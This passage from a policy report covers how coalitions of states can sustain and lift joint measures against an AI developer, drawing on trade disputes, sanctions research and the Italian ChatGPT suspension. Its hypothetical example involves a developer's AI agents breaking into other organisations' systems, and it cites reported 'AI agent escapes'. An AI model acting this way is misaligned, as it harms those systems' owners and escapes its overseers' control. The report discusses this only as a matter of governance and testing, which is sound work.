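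Canada gained little from its concession except a return to negotiations. The Wire Report's *Canada’s retreat from digital services tax sparks questions* (2025) had described experts' doubts about whether Canada's other online laws would survive, and the retreat on streaming supported those doubts. But nobody knows what would have happened if Canada had kept the tax. Duties applied to only about 15% of American imports from Canada by value in 2025, so Trump could have done much more damage.

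Britain kept its digital services tax and still got a trade deal in May 2025 (Computer Weekly, *UK Digital Services Tax survives US trade negotiations*). Most of its goods faced a 10% American tariff. When Trump threatened a "big tariff" in April 2026, the Treasury called the tax fair and proportionate (Bloomberg Tax, *UK Defends Digital Services Tax as Fair Amid Trump Tariff Threat*, 2026). In August, after Washington warned that its threat of a 100% tariff was "not a bluff", Britain signalled that it might reconsider the tax (Ventura, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*, 2026). Campaigners then urged the government to keep the tax and extend it to AI companies (Tax Justice UK, *Don't cave in to Trump on digital services tax*, 2026).

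Governments can use a tax that Washington dislikes as leverage in trade talks. Experts interviewed for Moroses's *Digital Services Taxes May Give Leverage In US Trade Deals* (2026) expected governments to give up such taxes in return for wider agreements. Similarly, one member of a joint response to an AI developer might trade its measure for lower tariffs on cars, leaving the others to continue without it. Chatham House's *Putting the Digital Services Tax on the table in US negotiations* (2025) warns that even offering to give up the British tax could undermine wider attempts to regulate large technology companies.

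The EU discussed its own tax in late November 2026. António Costa, the president of the European Council, proposed a levy on companies with worldwide turnover above €750 million, at least €50 million of it in Europe. France, Denmark, Italy and Spain supported the levy and Ireland strongly opposed it, according to InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ αντιτίθενται στον ψηφιακό φόρο που συζητά η ΕΕ* (2026). The levy needs unanimous approval, as TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* notes, so Ireland could block it even without American pressure.

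Some governments seem less afraid than before. Chapman's *'Tide is turning'* summarises a Politico report in which diplomats and others linked the change partly to Trump's defeat in the midterm elections. One diplomat said that much of what Europe had feared from Washington had already happened. A threat deters less once the home state has imposed the penalty for another reason.

### The US–UK technology agreement

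Britain and the United States signed a Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit. It promised cooperation on AI, quantum computing and civil nuclear power, including joint work by the two countries' AI testing institutes. But it was not legally binding, and its text made it depend on progress with the trade deal reached that May.

The United States suspended its cooperation agreement with Britain in December 2025. El Balad's *الممثل التجاري الأمريكي : ترامب لا يمزح بشأن فرض رسوم 100% على بريطانيا* explains that Washington wanted concessions, including on the digital services tax. In August 2026, US Trade Representative Greer was still demanding that Britain follow Canada's example, though he set no deadline. Such an agreement can leave the weaker partner more exposed, because it gives the home state another benefit to withdraw. Britain would have been safer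 with binding terms and a separate procedure for trade disputes, if it could have got them.

### When the EU went ahead

Trump's August 2025 post condemned digital regulation as well as taxes, but the European Commission continued to enforce its rules. In September 2025 it fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, and Trump threatened a trade investigation the same day. In December the Commission opened a competition case over Meta's AI policy on WhatsApp despite American tariff pressure, according to Semafor's *EU opens antitrust investigation into Meta over AI use* (2025). It fined X the next day. On 9 December it opened a case over Google's use of publishers' material in its AI services, according to Mondaq's *AI Tools Under The Antitrust Spotlight*.

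The US government responded the same month. On 16 December the US Trade Representative's office threatened fees or restrictions on foreign services, and named European companies that had prospered in the American market, including the AI developer Mistral. On 23 December the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor speech. One was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act. The others worked for organisations that study or oppose online hate and disinformation.

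Visa bans do almost no harm to the home state, but they could weaken a coalition's evidence. One of the five people targeted was Imran Ahmed, who leads the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Weeks later, his organisation produced one of the main estimates of how many sexualised images Grok had made. Ahmed lives in the United States, and a judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him. A researcher without that protection might decide to study something else.

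The EU kept acting against American companies despite the penalties. The Commission opened its case over Grok a month after the visa bans, and it has since reached a preliminary finding that Meta failed to protect users from fraudulent advertisements, according to European Pravda's *У США стурбовані можливим рішенням Британії ввести додаткову плату за Netflix* (2026). The trade deal also survived, and the EU finalised it in May 2026 with a 15% limit on tariffs for most of its exports. Pressure on the EU continued, however, and Trump made his 100% threat the next month. Few other host states could take the same risk, because their markets matter much less to American companies.

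An AI case may provoke a stronger reaction. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* notes that Trump has made American dominance in AI a central aim. The Commission may also decide whether to open proceedings while Washington is choosing between a 15% and a 20% tariff for Europe.

### China and Lithuania

China has used similar trade pressure. In November 2021 Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius under the name "Taiwanese" instead of the usual "Taipei", which Beijing treated as a challenge to its claim over the island. Within weeks, Lithuanian exporters found that China's customs system no longer listed their country, so they could not clear their goods. According to the European Commission, Lithuania's exports to China in the first ten months of 2022 were 80% lower than a year earlier.

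China bought only about 1% of Lithuania's exports, so this did limited harm to the economy as a whole. More seriously, China also pressed multinational companies to stop using Lithuanian parts. German manufacturers with large sales in China then had a reason to want Lithuania to back down. A home state could do the same in an AI dispute by punishing a large member's companies for what a smaller member's regulator did.

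Beijing denied ordering a boycott, which made the pressure hard to prove. The EU began a case at the World Trade Organization in January 2022, suspended it two years later and let it lapse in 2025. Lithuania did not close the office. The dispute was about diplomacy rather than technology, so it shows how China applies pressure but not whether it would do so to protect a company like DeepSeek.

### The home state's argument

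Washington has some good reasons to complain about digital services taxes. According to the industry association CCIA, five companies paid about 90% of Britain's tax, and the US government believes all five are American. The Congressional Research Service's *Canada's Digital Services Tax Act* notes that US investigations from 2019 to 2021 found that such taxes discriminated against American firms. The European Commission replies that the taxes apply to all large companies, whatever their origin. But a government can choose a revenue threshold because it knows which companies exceed it.

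In *Digital Services Taxes State of Play*, Bunn argues that consumers bear most of the cost of these taxes, and recommends a neutral alternative, an ordinary value-added tax on digital services. A coalition should expect a similar objection if it bans an American model when a general safety rule would have fixed the problem.

The free speech complaint is stronger against some rules than others. A platform may apply one content policy worldwide because that is cheaper, so a European demand to remove posts can affect what Americans read. But the EU fined X for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and restricted access for researchers, and X could fix all of these without removing any opinions. An order to stop a chatbot from giving political answers would be much harder to defend than an order to stop it from breaking into computers.

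The home state could also reasonably suspect the coalition of protecting local rivals. Costa's budget proposal would favour European firms in defence purchases, and several governments want to replace American AI with their own. If a coalition restricts an American model and a member's own developer gains the customers, the home state can easily argue that the restriction was meant to help that developer.

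The best answer to retaliation is to treat companies from every state alike and publish the evidence. A coalition could define the prohibited conduct without reference to a company's size or nationality, check whether local and Chinese developers have done the same thing, and publish the comparison. European states could cite Ireland's €530 million fine in 2025 against the Chinese-owned platform TikTok over data transfers to China, and the similar commitments that Italy's consumer regulator accepted from DeepSeek and a French developer. If only one developer has broken the rule, the coalition has no comparison to publish and must rely on the evidence of the breach.

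Non-discriminatory measures will not necessarily stop threats of retaliation. Trump has kept threatening Europe over taxes that the Commission calls non-discriminatory. But such measures may persuade courts, members of Congress and American companies that would suffer from a trade war. They also give hesitant states a justification to offer their own exporters.

### Preparing for retaliation

The first defence against retaliation is to agree on the rules before the home state has a particular company to protect. Members could commit to responding to certain kinds of conduct by any developer, and to treating retaliation against one member as a matter for all. The home state would find it harder to claim that the rules were aimed at its firms, and a member that wanted to leave would have to break a public promise.

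Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, may try something like this. He wants the G20 to adopt an AI pact at its summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises a Politico report. One person familiar with the plan compared it to a "coalition of the willing". But Burnham also needs approval from the United States and China, the two main home states. They are unlikely to approve a promise by host states to resist their pressure, so host states would probably have to make it separately.

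Members can also agree to take countermeasures together. Suppose a home state gains 15 by protecting its developer and loses 4 for each state that retaliates against it. A single victim could not deter it, but if five members acted together, it would lose 20. However, four of the five have not been attacked, and each would prefer to avoid the dispute. They are more likely to keep their promise if they have already passed the necessary laws and chosen measures that do them little harm, such as excluding the home state's firms from some public contracts.

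Members can also compensate any member that the home state retaliates against. If retaliation costs one of five equally rich members 100, and all five share the loss, each pays 20. The home state then gains less by targeting the weakest member. Lithuania had to rely mostly on its own money when China restricted its trade. In 2022 the European Commission approved €130 million in aid for the companies affected, but Lithuania funded it. A common fund would need a rule for deciding what counts as retaliation, because home states often give another reason for their measures, as with the November 2026 tariff proposals, which are officially about factories.

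The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law in force since December 2023, is the most developed defence. It applies when another country restricts or threatens to restrict trade or investment to make the EU or a member state change a decision. A visa ban alone would probably not qualify.

| Step | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the case | Commission | Normally four months |
| Find that coercion exists | Member governments, by qualified majority | Eight weeks, normally ten at most |
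| Negotiate, and assess whether countermeasures are necessary | Commission | Normally six months |
| Adopt countermeasures | Commission, unless a qualified majority of governments blocks them | Start date set in the decision |

Countermeasures under the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument must be proportionate to the harm and can include tariffs and limits on services, investment, public contracts and intellectual property rights. The power to restrict services matters most in a dispute with the United States, which sells far more digital services to Europe than it buys. The Commission can also coordinate with other countries facing similar pressure, so Britain or Canada could act alongside the EU.

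The main weakness of the EU process is that it is slow. The steps before countermeasures could take about a year, whereas Canada gave way in two days. The Commission can act before the deadlines, but it still needs enough governments to agree. No single state can veto a finding of coercion, so Ireland could not protect an American company alone, but four or more governments representing over 35% of the EU's population could block the finding.

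The EU did not use the instrument in its first two years, even during the tariff dispute of 2025. It came closest in January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his plan to acquire Greenland. President Macron of France called on the EU to use the instrument, and Trump withdrew the threat within days. The prospect of countermeasures may have helped, but share prices had also fallen sharply and NATO's secretary general had offered Trump talks on Arctic security.

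## Keeping the measures in force and lifting them

A coalition can also weaken without any threat from the home state. Members keep paying for their measures after the incident has left the news, their companies ask for exemptions, and firms elsewhere take the business those companies lose. These pressures can lead to backsliding, where a state gradually withdraws from measures it had agreed to. Backsliding gives the developer a reason to wait instead of complying.

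### Why wider cooperation did not seem to help

By 2000, repeated statistical tests had found either no link or a negative one between cooperation and the success of sanctions, even though sanctions ought to work better when more states join. Drezner looked for an explanation in 110 cases from a dataset covering 1914 to 1990. The leading state got no cooperation in 55.5% of them, and only ten cases (9.1%) had significant cooperation.

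Sanctions with significant cooperation among states cost the target 3.6% of its gross national product on average, compared with about 1.0% for sanctions without cooperation. However, the greater damage did not seem to win more concessions.

Drezner tested three explanations, and the evidence did not support the first two. The first was that governments seek partners mainly in disputes where the target is least willing to give way. If so, cooperation should have been more common in territorial disputes and between old enemies, but it was not. The second was that states can agree among themselves only on a strict principle, which leaves no room for a compromise with the target. If so, sanctions over violated sovereignty should have lasted longer, but they did not.

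The third explanation was that coalitions reach an agreement and then fail to enforce it. If so, a target should concede less to a coalition it expects to collapse than to one determined state. Support from an international organisation should make collapse less likely. The table below, calculated from Drezner's estimates, compares coalitions with a state acting alone. A positive number means the target conceded more to the coalition than it would have to the single state. The scale has no natural unit.

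| Level of cooperation | Without an international organisation | With an international organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | −0.59 | −0.16 |
| Modest | −1.19 | +0.16 |
| Significant | −1.78 | +0.48 |

The evidence that coalitions without an organisation's support do worse is fairly strong. Coalitions with one have only a small advantage over a single state, and there were only 24 such cases. These figures compare cases in which the target suffered equal losses, but wider coalitions cause larger losses, which offsets about a quarter of the disadvantage in the middle column.

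The American grain embargo of 1980 shows how backsliding spreads. Eight days after President Carter announced it, Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community promised to limit their sales to the Soviet Union. Within days the Soviets offered Argentina 25% more than the market price, and Argentina pulled out. Australia and then Canada also began to sell more. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain that year.

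One departure is most likely to lead to others when the measures work only if every member takes part, because the remaining members then have no reason to stay. This is the case in the version of the four-state example with a 60% threshold.

According to Drezner, organisations keep members from abandoning joint measures mainly by reassuring them that the others are still complying. Organisations can also channel side payments and give ministers an answer to complaints from exporters. Members have a further reason to stay, because leaving damages an organisation they need for other purposes. A new body only for AI would lack this last advantage, so a coalition would probably do better to work through an organisation its members already value.

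Later research with newer data partly contradicts Drezner. Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan found in *Multilateral versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered* (2009) that multilateral sanctions succeeded more often than unilateral ones, so the original puzzle may have come partly from the older data. Bapat and colleagues then tested many proposed causes of success in different combinations and found that the involvement of an international institution and high costs to the target were the most reliable. This supports Drezner's view of organisations, but a government should not conclude that acting alone is better than acting with an informal group.

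### Firms that keep trading

A state can also stay in a coalition and quietly stop enforcing its own rules. Bapat and Kwon's *When Are Sanctions Effective?* (2014) models this choice. A government that enforces sanctions may put its own firms at a disadvantage to foreign competitors. If it does not enforce the sanctions, its firms have little reason to comply and the sanctions fail.

Suppose a cloud company earns 10 from a forbidden contract with a developer and would be fined 40 if caught. If it cares only about money, it will obey the rule only when the chance of being caught is above 25%. If its government cut inspections until that chance was 10%, the company would resume trading with the developer, and partner states that checked only whether the law was unchanged would not notice.

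Firms in states outside the coalition can trade openly with the target. Bryan Early, a political scientist, calls a state a trade-based sanctions buster if its trade with the target grows dramatically after others impose sanctions. In *Busted Sanctions*, he describes how Dubai became Iran's main centre for getting round American sanctions. This trade grew even faster after the United Arab Emirates, which includes Dubai, formed a military alliance with the United States in 1994.

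A single state that undermined American sanctions by trading with the target made them 30% less likely to succeed in a given year, according to *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies* (2014), Early's essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound. Early studied nearly a hundred cases between 1950 and 2002. If sanctions would otherwise have a 10% chance of working each year, one such state reduces this to 7%, and the chance of success within five years falls from 41% to 30%.

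The closest military allies of the United States were far more likely than other countries to become sanctions busters. A coalition acting against an AI developer should therefore not assume that friendly governments outside the coalition will restrain their own companies.

Other states undermined sanctions by giving the target aid. Early found that sanctions were about 9% less likely to succeed in a year when the target's foreign aid rose modestly. But targets that came to depend on aid were vulnerable when donors reduced it. An AI developer's home state could similarly buy more of the developer's services to replace its lost foreign sales, but a developer that relied on government contracts could lose them after an election.

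### Controls on chip-making equipment

The American-led controls on selling chip-making equipment to China are the closest recent case of allies trying to keep joint restrictions in place while their companies lose sales. On 7 October 2022, the United States restricted the Chinese industry's access to advanced chips, design software and manufacturing equipment. CSIS's *Seismic Shift* describes the equipment rules as covering American machines that had no foreign alternative. But Thubron's *Netherlands and Japan agree to restrict export of chipmaking tools to China* reports that American toolmakers feared ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for machines that print circuits onto chips, would take the business they had lost.

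Japan and the Netherlands agreed in January 2023 to impose their own export controls. Japan's took effect that July and the Dutch ones in September. In October the United States tightened its rules, according to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*. A year later the Netherlands required licences for more machines, according to TRT World's *Netherlands is expanding export restrictions for processor chip machines*, but it decided each application separately and denied that this was an export ban.

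ASML expected to lose 10–15% of its equipment sales in China in 2024 because of the controls, according to Mint's *US-China tech war*. But China's share of its equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, before falling back, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Chinese companies had bought older machines that were still legal. They had done the same after the Netherlands blocked the sale of ASML's most advanced machines in 2019, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

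Other companies besides ASML also benefited. The five largest toolmakers, three of them American, legally sold China $38 billion of equipment in 2024. This was 66% more than in 2022, the Taipei Times reported, and nearly 39% of their combined worldwide sales, according to PYMNTS.

Some of the growth came from allied firms filling in for American suppliers. ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron substantially increased their sales to restricted Chinese firms as Washington tightened its rules for American companies, according to The Standard's *US report says European giant others sell to Chinese military linked companies*. The figures come from an investigation by a US House of Representatives committee, which blamed differences between the American, Japanese and Dutch rules, according to ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* (2025). But the committee wanted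 stricter controls on everyone, and its evidence shows that restricted Chinese firms were also among the American toolmakers' biggest customers. The committee's *Selling the Forges of the Future* adds that the US government had licensed some sales to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker.

Maintenance was another gap. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that American companies are barred from servicing equipment in advanced Chinese chip factories, but Dutch and Japanese companies are still allowed to. Chinese factories now have at least 340 of ASML's older type of machine, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that without maintenance, their output would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months. This gap may therefore matter more than future sales.

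People disagree about whether the controls have worked. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* argues that they have significantly set back Chinese production of AI chips. Industry insiders estimate that only about 40% of the advanced chips Chinese factories make on the older machines are usable, compared with the usual 80%. However, CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* warns that the controls encourage Chinese buyers to replace American suppliers. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. The controls may well have slowed China for several years while giving it a stronger reason to do without foreign equipment.

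In 2026 Congress tried to close the gaps by pressing the allies. The MATCH Act, introduced in April, originally gave them 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before the United States applied its own rules to their companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. By December the reported deadline had grown to eight months. That month congressional leaders agreed to attach the measure to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. They had softened a ban on servicing restricted machines to a requirement that companies get American permission. The bill had not yet become law.

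The US currently exempts close allies from many of its controls on foreign-made goods. McGuire (2025) proposed suspending these exemptions until the allies fully matched the American rules. This might stop the backfilling, but it would replace agreement with coercion. The Dutch government wants the MATCH Act withdrawn. ASML's finance chief has estimated that a complete servicing ban would cut the company's revenue by 14–15%. The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, in *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*, quoted the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, as saying that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed".

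The Trump administration also weakened the US case by letting Nvidia sell some advanced AI chips to Chinese customers while Congress was asking the Netherlands to give up more sales. The Dutch have a reasonable complaint about how the burden is shared, much as Europeans did over the Soviet gas pipeline.

The Netherlands kept its export controls on chipmaking equipment and widened them in 2024. But the allies had agreed to restrict less than the United States wanted, and Chinese buyers turned to the equipment that was still legal to buy. A coalition's measures can therefore lose much of their effect even when its members keep to them.

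These controls target a country's whole industry, while measures in an AI case would target one developer's conduct. China cannot end the controls by repairing a product, so it has strong reason to stockpile machines and build its own. For a developer that knows exactly what it has to change, complying often costs less than waiting.

### Replacing or evading a blocked AI service

A company that uses an AI model through a simple programming interface may be able to switch to a rival within days, whereas new lithography machines take years to develop. Easy switching helps governments keep a block in place, because users lose less. Unlike backfilling by a supplier, switching does not help the blocked developer, which still loses the sales.

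Blocking a service does little for safety if users switch to a rival with the same fault. A coalition that restricts one image generator should test the services users are likely to choose next. The rival's home state gains from the block, so it may be the least willing to lift it.

Some users will get round a block instead of switching. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, by David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, compares the work of over 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries after Italy lost access to ChatGPT in 2023. The Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians used tools that hide a user's location much more.

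How much evasion matters depends on the purpose of the block. If a fifth of paying customers keep their subscriptions by hiding their location, the developer still loses 80% of its sales in that country, which may be enough pressure. But if the government wants to stop people from using the model to attack computers, the attackers are probably among those most willing to evade the block.

If the developer has published the model's weights, members should not make the removal of every copy a condition for lifting their measures, because the developer could never meet it. Members could still stop companies from hosting the model, exclude it from government systems or restrict the developer's later products.

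A coalition against an AI developer also has less time than most governments that impose sanctions. In Early's cases, targets without outside support were most likely to give way after four to ten years. By then, a developer would have replaced the model several times. The coalition probably needs to tighten or end any measures that have not changed the developer's behaviour within a year.

### Signs of backsliding

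Backsliding is easiest to see in what governments allow. A member may keep renewing temporary exemptions or grant new ones without an end date. It may stop sending reports to its partners or opening cases against companies that break the rules. A ministry may resume buying the restricted model as part of another company's product. Ministers may start mentioning the measures in trade talks, as Britain did with its digital services tax.

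Members can help check whether the measures are being enforced by tracking the developer's sales in each state. If revenue recovers in one state but stays low in the others, that state has probably stopped enforcing the measures. If revenue recovers everywhere, the measures may have been too narrow, as the early controls on chip-making equipment were. Members should also ask cloud providers for their figures. A fall in the number of penalties could mean either weak enforcement or good compliance.

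Regular reviews would make these signs harder to ignore. Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a coalition bars its members' governments from buying a developer's models, after the developer's agents have broken into other organisations' systems. Its timetable could look like this.

| Date | What members do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2027 | Report the orders they have issued and the exemptions they have granted | A member that has issued no order has until 1 May to do so |
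| 1 June 2027 | Compare their reports with purchasing records and cloud providers' sales | They close gaps and give every exemption an end date |
| 1 September 2027 | Examine the evidence that the developer has fixed the problem | They begin to lift the measures, keep them or make them stricter |
| 1 March 2028 | Vote on whether to continue | The measures end unless a majority wants to keep them |

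The renewal rule matters for the measures themselves as well as for exemptions. From 2015 the EU renewed its economic sanctions against Russia for six months at a time, and each renewal needed every government's consent. Suppose a coalition of ten has the same rule and each member is 95% likely to agree, independently of the others. The measures then have a 60% chance of surviving one vote but only a 13% chance of surviving four. A developer that knew this might well wait for the measures to lapse.

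Requiring unanimity to end the measures would cause the opposite problem, because a single member with a competing company could keep them in force after the developer had complied. Renewal by majority vote avoids both problems, although a state that loses the vote may still stop enforcing the measures.

### How Italy suspended and restored ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's privacy authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train models, and did not check users' ages. ChatGPT had also exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details ten days before the order. OpenAI blocked access from Italy the day after the order.

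The two sides met by video on 5 April. On 11 April the Garante set out what OpenAI had to do and by when.

| Condition | Deadline in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Explain on its website how it processes personal data | 30 April |
| Let people object to the use of their data for training, and ask for corrections or deletion | 30 April |
| Base its use of data for training on consent or legitimate interest, not on its contract with users | 30 April |
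| Ask users in Italy to confirm their age | When service resumed |
| Run an information campaign in the Italian media | 15 May |
| Submit a plan for checking ages | 31 May |
| Put the age checks into operation | 30 September |

OpenAI restored ChatGPT on 28 April, four weeks after blocking it. It had published more information, added an age question and created an EU-wide form for objecting to the use of personal data. It had not fully met every condition. OpenAI said that, for technical reasons, it could not yet correct false statements about people, so it offered to delete the information instead. The Garante welcomed the progress and let the service return while its investigation continued.

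Italy had obtained changes for people in many other countries, even though no other European authority had suspended ChatGPT. OpenAI later said that the Garante's fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue for the period, which implies that it had earned less than €1 million there. The loss of Italian sales alone probably did not persuade OpenAI to make the changes. European privacy authorities had set up a joint task force on ChatGPT in April, and OpenAI had good reason to fear that others would follow Italy.

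The legal case outlasted the suspension by years. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine, partly for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis. It also sent the file to the Irish authority, which had become OpenAI's lead regulator. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome reportedly annulled the fine in March 2026. By then, the new information and the objection form had been available to Italians for almost three years. A regulator that waited for a final judgment before demanding changes would have obtained none in that time.

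### Conditions for lifting joint measures

The Garante gave OpenAI a list of specific tasks rather than a general instruction to respect privacy. A coalition should write its list when it adopts the measures, because members may otherwise add demands later. A developer that expects new demands has less reason to meet the existing ones.

Some conditions need a number. In the example of the agents that broke into other systems, members could require that a model enter no system outside its test in 1,000 attempts to tempt it into doing so. Passing would not prove the model safe, because a model that intrudes in one of every 1,000 attempts on average would still pass about 37% of the time. With 3,000 attempts, it would pass about 5% of the time. Members should agree in advance on the number of attempts, the version of the model, and the safeguards that testers may switch off.

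The Garante both set the conditions and judged whether OpenAI had met them. This was quick, but members of a coalition with unequal commercial ties would be less willing to trust one authority. They could have two teams check the remedy, as with other joint tests, and set a deadline for the teams' report so that neither could delay the decision indefinitely.

A staged return would reduce the harm if the remedy failed. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the remedy does not work, and a full return would then cause harm of 100. The expected harm is 20. Members could instead begin with a trial that causes harm of only 10 if the remedy has failed and has an 80% chance of revealing the failure. The expected harm then falls to 6, with 2 from the trial and 4 from failures it misses. However, a trial delays the return for everyone outside it, which matters most if hospitals or other essential services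 depend on the model.

Lifting measures in stages also gives the developer something to gain from partial compliance. Drezner describes how most of the sanctions on South Africa stayed in force from 1989, when the government began making concessions, until it had dismantled every part of apartheid. That suited a demand based on principle, but a developer that has handed over its records and needs another six months to retrain a model has less reason to cooperate if members treat it as though it had done nothing.

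Coalitions also need a way to restore measures quickly. Grok was still producing sexual deepfakes in June 2026, months after three governments had unblocked it. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, any one of several participants could bring back UN sanctions, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany began the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise them, so the sanctions were legally back in force without the consensus among major powers that had made them effective.

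Members may still disagree about whether the developer has complied. If a majority is satisfied, the joint measures should end, but a dissenting state could keep its own restrictions under its own law and publish its reasons. Aviation authorities did much the same when they cleared the 737 MAX on different dates. Keeping separate restrictions works better for measures against sales than for limits on chips or capital, because one large supplier could undo those limits by resuming supply.

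A state that lifts its measures before the majority agrees endangers the coalition, because others may follow. Members could require any state planning to do so to give 30 days' notice and share any evidence behind its decision. If the evidence is good, they could all lift the measures together. If the state is leaving because of the cost, the other members would have a month to offer it help or a milder measure. The grain exporters had less time than that before Argentina pulled out.
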